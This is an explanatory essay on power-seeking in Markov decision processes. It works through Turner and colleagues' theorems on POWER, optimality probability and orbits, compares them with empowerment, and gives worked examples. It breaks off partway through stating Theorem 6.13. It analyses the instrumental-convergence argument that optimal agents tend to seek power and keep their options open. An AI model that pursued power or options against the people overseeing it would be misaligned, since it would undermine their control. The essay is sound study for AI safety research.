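# Does having more options predict what optimal policies do in Markov decision processes?

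## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Theorists in this field often want to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. One way is to reason from everyday experience, where money helps with most things a person might want and staying alive helps with nearly all of them. Someone in front of an open door can do whatever someone in front of a locked door can do, and more. Applied to artificial agents, this reasoning has become the shorthand claim that an agent tends to take whichever action leaves it more options, because more options mean more power.

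The claim that having more options predicts what optimal policies do is too vague to be true or false. A testable version is that if an agent can do more after action 1 than after action 2, then action 1 is optimal for more reward functions than action 2 is. A reward function, the usual mathematical stand-in for a goal, assigns a number to each situation the agent may be in. An action is optimal for a reward function if the agent could not get more reward overall by doing something else at that point.

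This claim has two steps, one from options to power and one from power to optimal choice, and either can fail. Ten doors that all open onto the same yard are ten options in some sense, but they give a person no more power than one door would. Even when options do give power, that power may not affect the optimal choice. A second degree would open more jobs to a nurse, but if she already has the job she wants, she has no reason to enrol.

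The idea predates its mathematical treatment. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that is present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a closely related idea the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He added that this does not make behaviour easy to predict, since an agent may pursue such an aim by means that nobody thought of. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked the narrower question of which action is optimal in a Markov decision process,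 where the answer can be calculated or proved.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* gives the power version of the thesis roughly as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals, and hence will pursue it. The step from finding power useful to pursuing it is easy to miss in such a short statement, but it needs its own argument.

### A world with four states

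A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on what happened before. A state is a complete description of the situation. In the video game Pac-Man, the state would be the whole screen, including the ghosts, not just the player's position.

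A very small MDP can introduce the other concepts. The example and its arithmetic don't come from a published source, so the working appears in full. An agent starts in a Hall and must leave at once. It can go down to a Cellar, whose door locks behind it, or up to a Library, which is joined to a Garden by an open door. Each action here always leads to the same place, though in other MDPs the outcome can depend on chance.

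| State | Where the agent can be one step later | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Cellar or Library | start, with no way to stay or return |
| Cellar | Cellar | terminal state |
| Library | Library or Garden | 1-cycle |
| Garden | Garden or Library | 1-cycle |

A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can stay forever. A terminal state is one it can never leave, so every terminal state is a 1-cycle, but the Library is a 1-cycle without being terminal. A loop is any cycle of one or more states that the agent can repeat forever. This world has four loops: staying in the Cellar, staying in the Library, staying in the Garden, and moving back and forth between the Library and the Garden. Alternating is never strictly better than staying in one or the other, as Turner and colleagues point out for a pair of states connected in the same way.

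A policy is a rule that fixes one action for each state. The Hall, the Library and the Garden have two actions each and the Cellar has one, so there are eight policies. Each state has a reward, a number that the agent collects at every step it spends there. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.5 a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a larger discounted total.

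Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for the Hall, 0.7 for the Cellar, 0.4 for the Library and 0.9 for the Garden. The Garden has the highest reward, but the agent must pass through the Library, which has the lowest, to reach it. At γ = 0.5, going down earns a total of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, because the discount weights on all later steps (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) sum to 1. Going up and then out to the Garden earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.15, so down is optimal. At γ = 0.9, down earns 6.8 and up earns 8.15, so up is optimal. The totals are equal at γ = 0.6. With the same reward function, either action can be optimal, depending on how much weight the agent gives to the distant future.

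At γ = 1, discounted totals become infinite, so theorists instead compare average reward per step over an unlimited run. This average depends only on the loop in which the agent ends up. The step through the Library therefore doesn't affect it, and the comparison is between 0.7 and 0.9.

### From one reward function to many

In the claim, an action is optimal "for more reward functions", but we can't compare actions by counting reward functions because there are infinitely many, even for four states. Turner and colleagues instead use an action's optimality probability, which is the probability, over randomly drawn reward functions, that some optimal policy takes the action. The word "some" covers ties. If every room had the same reward, down and up would both be optimal, and that reward function would count for both.

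The simplest way to draw the rewards is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Such rewards are called IID (independent and identically distributed). A common choice is the uniform distribution, under which every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Under uniform IID rewards, the four-state world has an exact answer. The rewards of the Cellar, the Library and the Garden are *c*, *l* and *g*. We can ignore the Hall's reward because it is the same whichever way the agent goes. Going down yields *c* at every later step. Going up yields *l* at the next step and the larger of *l* and *g* at every step after that. The weighted average reward over all later steps is therefore *c* for going down and *l* + γ·max(0, *g* − *l*) for going up.

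Because *c* is uniform, the chance that it falls below any number *m* between 0 and 1 is *m* itself. The probability that up is optimal therefore equals the average of *l* + γ·max(0, *g* − *l*). The average of *l* is 1/2. Two independent uniform draws lie 1/3 apart on average and *g* is the larger half of the time, which makes the average of max(0, *g* − *l*) equal to 1/6. The result:

$$P(\text{up is optimal}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

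An agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) is choosing between two rooms with equal prospects, so going upstairs is optimal with probability 1/2. At γ = 0.9 the probability is 0.65, and at γ = 1 it is 2/3, because each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best and two of them are upstairs. Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* has a similar example in which an agent either takes candy at once or waits and then chooses between chocolate and a hug. Waiting is optimal with probability 1/2 for the most short-sighted agents and 2/3 for the most far-sighted.

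So the claim holds in this world at every γ above 0, but it depends on how the rewards are drawn. If the Cellar always had a reward of 1 and every other state had 0, down would be optimal with probability 1. IID rewards avoid this because every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution. The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't assume IID rewards. They instead compare each reward function with the versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states.

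### Power as an average

The middle term of the argument still needs a definition, and one candidate is the number of states the agent can reach. In a deterministic environment, an existing measure called empowerment is the logarithm of that number. Turner and colleagues object that this requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. From the Hall, for example, the agent could be in either of two states after one step and in any of three after two.

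They start instead from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Someone under physical restraint has little power because most goals are then harder to pursue, whatever they happen to be. In an MDP, the ability to achieve one particular goal is the optimal value *V\**, the largest discounted total that any policy can earn from a given state. Averaging over randomly drawn reward functions gives the ability to achieve goals in general. With two adjustments, this average becomes the measure that they write in capitals, POWER:

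$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state, *R* is a randomly drawn reward function and 𝔼 is the average over draws. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot affect. The discount weights on later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction in front divides by that sum, turning the total into a weighted average on the same scale as the rewards.

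The Cellar's POWER is 1/2, because an agent there gets the Cellar's reward forever and uniform rewards average 1/2. The Library's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate, because the agent can be in the better of two rooms from the next step on, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. The Hall's POWER depends on γ. When γ is near 0, only the next room matters and the agent can choose the better of two, so the POWER is again about 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the agent can choose the best of three, and the POWER rises to 3/4.

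These figures come from the average of the largest of *n* independent uniform draws. The chance that all *n* draws fall below *x* is *x* to the power *n*, so this average is *n*/(*n* + 1). When γ is near 1, a state from which the agent can reach one terminal state and no other loop has POWER 1/2. With two reachable terminal states the POWER is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. Each additional terminal state adds less. The fourth adds 1/20, and the hundredth adds about 1/10,000.

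Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER. Up therefore seeks more POWER than down, 2/3 against 1/2. The definition only compares actions with each other, so an action can seek more POWER than another and still lose POWER. For a far-sighted agent, both moves out of the Hall lose POWER because the Hall itself has 3/4, but up loses less. Turner's forum post compares this with money, which people accumulate in order to spend.

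The definition also allows a state with more options to have less power. In the same post, two flatmates agree that one will pick today's ice-cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. Who has more power depends on how much next year matters. For a numerical example, suppose one state leads directly to a choice between two terminal states, and another leads into a corridor that ends, one step later, in a choice among three. The first state has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate. The second has POWER 1/2 + γ/4, because the corridor's own reward, 1/2 on average, gets weight 1 − γ and the best of the three terminal rewards, 3/4 on average, gets weight γ. Below γ = 2/3, the second state has less POWER than the first, even though it can reach more terminal states.

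POWER measures how well the agent does on average after an action, while optimality probability measures how often the action is optimal, by whatever margin. The difference is hard to see in the four-state world, where Up is optimal with probability 2/3 at γ = 1 and the Library's POWER is also 2/3. The two values match only because the alternative to Up involves a single uniform draw. If one action led to two terminal states and another led to three different ones, POWER for a far-sighted agent would be 2/3 against 3/4, while the optimality probabilities would be 2/5 and 3/5. Turner and colleagues liken the difference to that between a mean and a median. An action can have the higher average because it yields much more reward under a minority of reward functions and slightly less under the rest. Their paper includes a small world in which the action that seeks more POWER is optimal less often.

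## Exact calculation: three ways to count options

"More options" can mean at least three things. The action count is how many actions the agent has in the state that a move leads to. The state count is how many states it could still visit after the move, including the one where it lands. The loop count is how many loops it could end up in. In the world with the Hall and the Cellar, going up leads to two actions, two states and three loops, while going down leads to one of each. Going up scores higher on all three counts, so this world can't show which count, if any, predicts the optimal action, but slightly larger worlds can. Most of the worlds below, like this one, don't come from a published source.

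### Where every count succeeds

Suppose an agent must choose between two moves. One leads to a junction with *n* exits, each into a different terminal state, and the other to a junction with *m* such exits. The agent can't stay in either junction or go back. Rewards are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

When γ is near 1, the single step at the junction hardly matters, and the agent simply wants the terminal state with the highest reward. Each of the *n* + *m* terminal states is equally likely to be that one, and *n* of them lie behind the first junction. So:

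$$P(\text{first move is optimal}) = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

The shape of the reward distribution makes no difference here, because only the ranking of the terminal states matters. All three counts correctly predict which choice is more likely to be optimal, and the action count and the loop count also give the exact odds.

At γ = 0, the exits make no difference because only the junctions' own rewards count, as with the two rooms next to the Hall. Each move is therefore optimal with probability 1/2.

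Between these extremes, the larger side always has at least an even chance of being optimal. If *n* is larger than *m*, blocking the surplus exits gives the two sides the same layout and reward distribution, so each is optimal half the time. Reopening those exits can raise the best total on the larger side but never lower it, and doesn't affect the other side. Turner and colleagues use the same idea, that the larger side contains a copy of the smaller one, to prove a much more general result.

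The smallest case, two terminal states against one, shows how quickly the advantage grows. Take uniform rewards and a γ of at least 1/2. Measured against the terminal rewards, the difference between the two junctions' own rewards has weight *q* = (1 − γ)/γ. Call the size of this weighted difference *y*. If it favours the larger side, that side is optimal whenever the single terminal reward falls below the better of the other two plus *y*, which has probability 2/3 + *y* − *y*² + *y*³/3. If it favours the smaller side, the probability is 2/3 − *y* + *y*³/3. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 2/3 − *y*²/2 + *y*³/3. The gap between two uniform draws has an average square of 1/6 and an average cube of 1/10, which gives:

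$$P(\text{larger side is optimal}) = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{q^2}{12} + \frac{q^3}{30}$$

This is about 0.617 at γ = 0.5 and 0.666 at γ = 0.9, so in this world the limit of 2/3 is a good approximation even if the agent isn't extremely patient.

### Counting actions

Counting the available actions can be useful. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) points out that mobility, the number of distinct moves open to a player, is a powerful heuristic in the board game Othello. But this count covers only one step, and it fails even in an environment as simple as a corridor.

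Let one move lead to a junction with five terminal states. The other leads into a corridor with a single exit, beyond which is a junction with fifty. The action count is five against one. When γ is near 1, the best of the fifty-five terminal states lies beyond the corridor with probability 50/55, or 10/11. Adding more terminal states at the far end brings this probability as close to 1 as we like, and the action count stays at five against one. (At low γ the five have a slight advantage, but that is because the agent reaches them sooner.)

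Counting actions fails in a different way when some actions are duplicates. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a state if they lead to every next state with the same probabilities. For example, one room might have 100 buttons that all send the agent to the same terminal state, while a second room has two buttons that send it to two others. The first room has more actions, but the second is the better choice for a far-sighted agent with probability 2/3. Adding a thousand more duplicate buttons to the first room wouldn't change the odds, whatever the discount rate, because the most the agent can earn there doesn't depend on how many duplicate buttons there are.

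Duplicates can matter to an agent that has to discover what its actions do. Turner and colleagues describe a world with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, in which the agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. By the formula above, right is optimal with probability 3/5 when γ is near 1. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly never find the third and fourth states. It would know of two terminal states on the left and one on the right, and the best of those three is on the left with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues accept that, in a sense, left gives this agent more power, and they define a variant of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually follow instead of the optimal ones.

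### Counting states

Counting states gives the right answer in both cases, with 6 states against 52 in the corridor world and 2 against 3 in the world with the buttons. It gives the wrong answer with a longer corridor.

Suppose one move leads into a corridor of ten states that ends in a terminal state, and the other leads to a junction with two terminal states. The first move makes 11 states reachable and the second makes 3. The agent collects each corridor state's reward once and the terminal state's reward forever, so only the three terminal states matter as γ approaches 1. The one at the end of the corridor is the best of them with probability 1/3, so the probability that the first move is optimal approaches 1/3. The limit would be the same for a corridor of a thousand states.

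The longer the corridor, the closer γ must be to 1 to count as "near 1." The ten corridor states carry a share 1 − γ¹⁰ of the total discount weight, which is 65% at γ = 0.9 and still almost 10% at γ = 0.99. An agent in the corridor has no choices, so under uniform rewards it gets a weighted average of eleven independent draws, which is distributed symmetrically around 1/2. If the junction had only one exit, its average would also be symmetric around 1/2, and the two sides would be equally likely to be better. The second exit can only improve the junction's side, so despite the weight on its states, the corridor has at most an even chance of being optimal at any γ.

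The state count would have been right if the agent could stay in any state after its first move. Each of those states would then be a 1-cycle, with eleven on the corridor side and three on the other, so the corridor would be optimal with probability 11/14 in the limit. A far-sighted agent therefore benefits from a state on its route only if it can stay there or return to it.

### Counting loops

The loop count is correct in all the worlds so far, as expected, since average reward depends only on the loop the agent ends up in. But a raw count includes many loops that are never worth choosing. For example, suppose an agent can stay in any of three rooms or move directly from one to another. It can stay in one room (three loops), go back and forth between two (three more), or circle through all three in either direction (two more), which makes eight loops. If the alternative is a junction with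 four terminal states, the raw count favours the rooms eight to four.

The rooms are nevertheless optimal with probability only 3/7 as γ approaches 1. As with the Library and the Garden, moving between rooms is never strictly better than staying in the best one. Turner and colleagues call such behaviour dominated, and their results can ignore it. Without the dominated loops, the rooms have three options against four for the other move, so the count correctly predicts which move is more likely to be optimal. Even this corrected count can fail if the two moves share some of their options, if some loops are longer than others, or if chance determines where the agent ends up.

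### Empowerment

Empowerment is a more sophisticated measure related to the state count. Turner and colleagues chose POWER over it. Klyubin and colleagues present empowerment as a generalisation of mobility. They wanted a task-independent measure of how good a situation is for an organism. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

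One way to understand the definition is to imagine an agent sending a message to its later self. It chooses a sequence of *n* actions, and the later self sees only what the sensors show at the end. The more sequences produce distinguishable readings, the more information gets through. Empowerment is the largest amount that could get through, usually in bits:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n)$$

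Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount that the final reading *S*ₙ reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of randomising the actions. In a deterministic world, where every sequence has one outcome, making all reachable readings equally likely achieves this maximum, so empowerment is the logarithm of their number. Salge and colleagues map empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze where an agent can move in four directions or stand still. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but empowerment across the maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense, so a box that it can push but can't perceive adds nothing. In the MDPs here the agent sees the whole state, so readings and states are the same thing.

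Empowerment avoids some of the mistakes of the simple counts. Duplicate actions don't affect it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates this with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Choosing among them uniformly would convey almost no information, but empowerment is the maximum over all action distributions, which is reached by using the odd action half the time. The result is log 2, the value for two distinct choices. Empowerment also handles the ten-state corridor. It is 0 bits there, because the agent can be in only one place after any given number of steps, and 1 bit at the junction.

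But the choice of *n*, which Turner and colleagues call arbitrary, can reverse the ranking. In the world with five terminal states against fifty, one-step empowerment is 2.3 bits at the nearer junction and 0 in the corridor, while two-step empowerment is 2.3 bits at the junction and 5.6 in the corridor. A very long horizon doesn't always solve the problem. Salge and colleagues note that with 100 steps the agent could get from any square of the maze to any other, so empowerment would be the same, log 100, at every square.

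Turner and colleagues add three cases in which they think empowerment misjudges control. In one, empowerment depends on whether the horizon *n* is odd or even, so it has no limit as *n* grows. This happens, for example, when the agent starts in a state that leads to two others, each of which leads only back to the start. After an odd number of steps the agent can be in either of the two other states (1 bit), and after an even number it must be back at the start (0 bits). By contrast, POWER under uniform rewards converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time in the better of the two other states, worth 2/3 on average, and half in the starting state, worth 1/2.

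In the other two cases, the agent passes through a black state and later reaches a red one. It can choose the two states independently in one case, but in the other its choice of black state fixes the red one. Empowerment is the same in both at every horizon, because it measures where the agent could be at a given moment, not which combinations of states it could visit. Suppose there are two states of each colour and the red ones are terminal. If the left black state and the right red state each have reward 1 and the others have 0, an agent with independent choices collects both rewards, while one with linked choices may have to give up one of them. Under uniform rewards at γ = 1/2, POWER is 2/3 with independent choices. With linked choices, the agent gets the black-red pair with the higher average reward. The two averages differ by 7/30 in expectation, so POWER is 1/2 + 7/60, or about 0.617.

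Defenders of empowerment have answers to these cases. Klyubin and colleagues already mentioned a variant that reads the sensors along the way. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest measuring the information between the agent's actions and its whole trajectory, with the agent limited to policies that take the same action whenever they are in the same state. The state with two exits then has an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon, since the agent either always takes one exit or always takes the other. The coloured worlds also have different values, with 1 bit for linked choices and 2 bits for independent ones.

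Later work develops this repair. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define empowerment over whole trajectories and let the agent react to what it observes. In a deterministic world, their measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also treats a definition with feedback as the right starting point. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, deal with the arbitrary horizon by measuring control over the agent's state at a random stopping time whose distribution depends on γ. They also prove that, in a finite world where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the average return from the agent's best available behaviour is at least a fixed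 multiple of the empowerment that its behaviours achieve.

These repairs still don't make empowerment rank states as POWER does. Counting trajectories brings back the problem with dominated loops. An agent in the three connected rooms has 3ⁿ possible trajectories over *n* steps, while an agent at the junction with four terminal states has only four, but for a far-sighted agent the rooms have POWER 3/4 and the junction has 4/5. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem. Given one interface that lets a person achieve any of their goals and another that gives them broad influence over things irrelevant to all of those goals, an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment can choose the second. In their simulations of random one-step worlds, empowerment was correlated with their goal-based measure of power, but the measures they compared agreed on the best state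 only about half the time.

Ji and colleagues also say that their theorem gives a lower bound and is "not a ranking result". Their counterexample compares a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two end states with a state from which it can aim at any of three but sometimes misses. Suppose that from the second state the agent hits its target with probability 0.8 and lands in each of the other two end states with probability 0.1. Noise reduces the second state's empowerment to 0.66 bits, below the first state's 1 bit. But under uniform rewards, the second state's POWER is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.675, slightly above the first state's 0.667.

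Turner and colleagues conclude that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment because it is defined using optimal value. That seems right for predicting what optimal policies do, but POWER, unlike empowerment, requires a distribution over rewards. Salge and colleagues designed empowerment for agents without a given task, and they acknowledge that an agent maximising it won't seek out a goal state that has low empowerment.

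The table compares the three simple counts in the worlds above, for continuous IID rewards and γ near 1. Each pair of numbers lists the first option before the second.

| Options | Action count | State count | Loop count | Probability of being optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with 3 terminal states; junction with 2 | 3 : 2, right | 4 : 3, right | 3 : 2, right | 3/5 : 2/5 |
| Junction with 5 terminal states; corridor leading to 50 | 5 : 1, wrong | 6 : 52, right | 5 : 50, right | 1/11 : 10/11 |
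| Room with 100 duplicate actions and 1 terminal state; room with 2 actions and 2 terminal states | 100 : 2, wrong | 2 : 3, right | 1 : 2, right | 1/3 : 2/3 |
| Ten-state corridor with 1 terminal state; junction with 2 | 1 : 2, right | 11 : 3, wrong | 1 : 2, right | 1/3 : 2/3 |
| Three connected rooms; junction with 4 terminal states | 3 : 4, right | 3 : 5, right | 8 : 4, wrong (3 : 4, right, without dominated loops) | 3/7 : 4/7 |

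## Proof: what the theorems require instead of a count

Turner and colleagues compare two sets of options rather than two counts. Their theorems apply when swapping some pairs of states matches everything the agent can do after one action with something it can do after another. This condition is harder to meet than having the larger count, but the conclusions aren't limited to IID rewards.

### Options as visit distributions

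The theorems need an exact meaning for "something the agent can do". Turner and colleagues use the visit distribution, which is the discounted count of how often a policy visits each state from a given start. A visit after *t* steps counts as γ to the power *t*:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *s* is the starting state, and **e** is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step *t* and a 0 for every other state. The average 𝔼 matters only if chance affects where the agent goes.

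In the world with the Hall and the Cellar, suppose the agent goes up and then stays in the Garden, with γ = 0.5. The visit distribution is 1 for the Hall, 0.5 for the Library, 0.5 for the Garden (0.25 + 0.125 + ...) and 0 for the Cellar. Multiplying these by the rewards used earlier and adding the results gives 1.15, as before. A policy's discounted total is always a weighted sum of this kind, so two policies with the same visit distribution earn the same total under every reward function, and duplicate actions make no difference because they add no new visit distributions.

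The eight policies in that world give only four visit distributions from the Hall. The agent can go to the Cellar, stay in the Library, pass through the Library and stay in the Garden, or alternate between the Library and the Garden. Alternating is dominated, but the other three are non-dominated, which means each is strictly better than all the others for some reward function and some γ between 0 and 1.

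A visit distribution depends on when the agent reaches a state as well as which state it reaches, so reaching a terminal state after two steps and reaching the same state after three are different options.

### The pairing argument

Turner and colleagues introduce the proof with a world of eight states, relabelled here.

| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or Dead end |
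| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R2 or R1 |
| Dead end | Dead end |

The left and right sides differ in only one way: the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

Suppose we swap L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and leave the other two states alone. This swap is an involution, meaning that doing it twice restores the original order. The swap turns every visit distribution on the left into one available on the right. For example, alternating between L2 and L1 becomes alternating between R2 and R1. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side. The reverse isn't true, because the right has six visit distributions and the left has only four.

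Suppose that some reward function makes left strictly better than right. Swap the rewards in the same way, so that R1 gets the reward L1 had, and so on. The agent can now earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before, so the new best total on the right is at least the old best total on the left. And whatever the agent does on the left now earns what its counterpart on the right earned before, so the new best total on the left is at most the old best total on the right. Together:

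$$\text{new left}\;\le\;\text{old right}\;<\;\text{old left}\;\le\;\text{new right}$$

The swap makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. The functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. The first inequality in the chain depends on the swap being its own inverse. If three states had rotated places instead, a second rotation wouldn't bring back the original rewards.

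Suppose an agent maximises average reward, and the rewards are 0.9 for L1, 0.2 for L2, 0.5 for R1, 0.6 for R2 and 0 elsewhere. Going left yields an average of 0.9, and going right yields 0.6. After the swap, going right yields 0.9, and the agent's best option on the left is to alternate between rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, which averages 0.55.

There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states. Right is better in the 12 cases where it has the 0.9, and left is better in the 6 cases where L1 has it. In the remaining 6 cases L2 has the 0.9, and the agent can collect it only every other step. Left is still better in four of these, but right is better in the two where L1 has the 0.2, because left then averages 0.55 and right gives 0.6. In total, right is better in 14 cases and left in 10, a count that isn't in the paper.

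### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by permuting which states get which rewards. The 24 assignments are part of one orbit, and the full orbit also includes variants that give these rewards to the other four states. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, the set of distributions produced by permuting the states in the same way. A single reward function can be treated as a distribution that puts all its probability on that function.

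Turner and colleagues describe "most" as a vote within each orbit. For two quantities *f*₁ and *f*₂ that depend on the distribution 𝒟, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions, *f*₁ ≥ *f*₂ holds for most distributions if every orbit satisfies:

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}'\text{ in the orbit}: f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\;\ge\;\#\{\mathcal{D}'\text{ in the orbit}: f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}$$

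This is weaker than "most" in everyday English. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough. It follows only that *f*₁ is at least as large as *f*₂ in at least half of each orbit. On the other hand, the inequality has to hold in every orbit, however strange the rewards. (It treats all members of an orbit alike, which doesn't mean that anyone is equally likely to write them down as goals.)

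When rewards are IID, permuting the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. A claim about most members of the orbit then becomes an ordinary inequality for that distribution. This is Lemma B.3 in the paper, and it connects the theorems to the probabilities calculated earlier. It applies to any distribution with a one-member orbit, including one that shuffles a fixed list of rewards at random among the states.

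In the eight-state world, then, right must be optimal at least as often as left under any IID distribution. The size of the gap for uniform rewards and γ near 1 can be calculated, though this calculation is again not from the paper. Call the rewards of L1 and L2 *a* and *b*. The best average on the left is *a* if *a* is larger, and (*a* + *b*)/2 if not. The chance that R1 and R2 both fall below a given value is that value squared, so the probability that left beats right is the expected square of left's best average. The two cases contribute 1/4 and 7/48, for a total of 19/48, so right beats left with probability 29/48, or about 0.60.

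Counting loops would not have revealed this, even with dominated loops excluded, because two loops remain on each side. The options are staying in L1 or alternating on the left, and staying in R1 or staying in R2 on the right.

### Results for any discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, *s* and *s′*. It assumes that the visit distributions from *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated visit distributions from *s′*. The conclusion is that, at every γ from 0 to 1,

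$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$$

for reward distributions with bounded support, which means that all rewards lie within some fixed range. The bound guarantees that the averages in the definition of POWER exist.

The second part of the proposition applies when *s* has a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy of the non-dominated ones from *s′*. The reverse statement, with ≤ in place of ≥, is then false at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so at least one orbit has more votes for *s* than for *s′*. Under continuous, bounded IID rewards, *s* also has strictly more POWER. Some orbits still have no strict majority. For example, a function that gives every state the same reward has an orbit of one and always produces a tie.

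The copy condition rules out comparisons in which the timing differs. In the earlier example, one state had a direct choice between two terminal states and the other had a corridor leading to three. No swap of states can turn a terminal state that the agent reaches in one step into one that it reaches in two, so Proposition 6.6 doesn't cover this pair. It shouldn't cover the pair, because the state with the corridor had less POWER at low γ.

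The result is also limited to comparing two states at a time. In the eight-state world, the Dead end has no more POWER than L1 for most distributions, and L1 has no more than R1 for most distributions. But the two majorities may consist of different members of the orbit, so, as Turner and colleagues note, it doesn't follow that all three states are in this order for most distributions.

Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Take two actions *a* and *a′* in state *s*, and suppose that the visit distributions of policies that take *a* in *s* contain a copy of those of policies that take *a′* there. Here the copy has to include the dominated ones as well. Two conclusions follow, each with its own extra condition, and both hold at every γ from 0 to 1:

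1. If the agent can't return to *s* after taking *a′*, then *a* leads to at least as much POWER on average as *a′*, for most bounded distributions.
2. If the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking *a*, *a′* or an equivalent action in *s*, then *a* has at least as high an optimality probability as *a′*, for most distributions, bounded or not.

As before, the reverse statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if *a* allows a visit distribution that lies outside the copy and is non-dominated among all visit distributions available from *s*.

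The no-return condition is needed because POWER includes everything the agent could do after *a′*. If the agent could return to *s* and then choose *a*, a comparison limited to policies that always choose *a′* in *s* would leave out part of that POWER.

The condition on other actions is needed because an optimal action must be at least as good as every alternative, not just the one in the comparison. Suppose the eight-state world had a fourth action leading from Start directly to R1. A reward function that makes left optimal because L1 has a high reward has a partner in which R1 has that reward. But in the partner, the new action could be better than right because it skips R0. The pairing would then no longer guarantee that right is optimal in the partner. When options overlap like this, the action with more of them can even be optimal less often.

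The Hall meets all these conditions. Swapping the Cellar and the Library turns the only route down into one of the routes up, the agent can never return to the Hall, and there is no third action. So by the proposition, up is optimal with probability at least 1/2 for any IID rewards and any γ, not just for the uniform rewards used in the exact calculation.

Turner and colleagues also say Proposition 6.9 suggests that, for a robot in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. The tentative wording is appropriate, because in an ordinary room the robot has several harmless moves that lead to the same places, so the condition for the second conclusion would usually fail. They describe the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 need as hard to satisfy.

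### Results for average reward

At γ = 1 the agent maximises average reward per step, and the timing problem disappears. Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions (RSDs). An RSD gives the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. It is the limit of (1 − γ) times the visit distribution as γ approaches 1. When nothing depends on chance, every RSD corresponds to a loop. From Start in the eight-state world there are six: all the time in L1, R1, R2 or the Dead end, half in L1 and half in L2, or half in R1 and half in R2, which is the only one that is dominated.

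Proposition 6.12 is the average-reward version of Proposition 6.6. If the RSDs from *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs from *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* at γ = 1, for most bounded distributions. The reverse is false if *s* has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy. A corridor that leads to fifty terminal states now has at least as much POWER, in this sense, as a junction that leads to five. But loops have to match in form, because swapping states can't turn a loop that splits time between two states into one that stays in a single state. In stochastic environments, the long-run share of time spent in each state has to match too.

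The paper's main result, Theorem 6.13, is about where the agent ends up. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of RSDs that are available from *s*. The theorem has two conditions:

- *D* contains a copy of *D′*.
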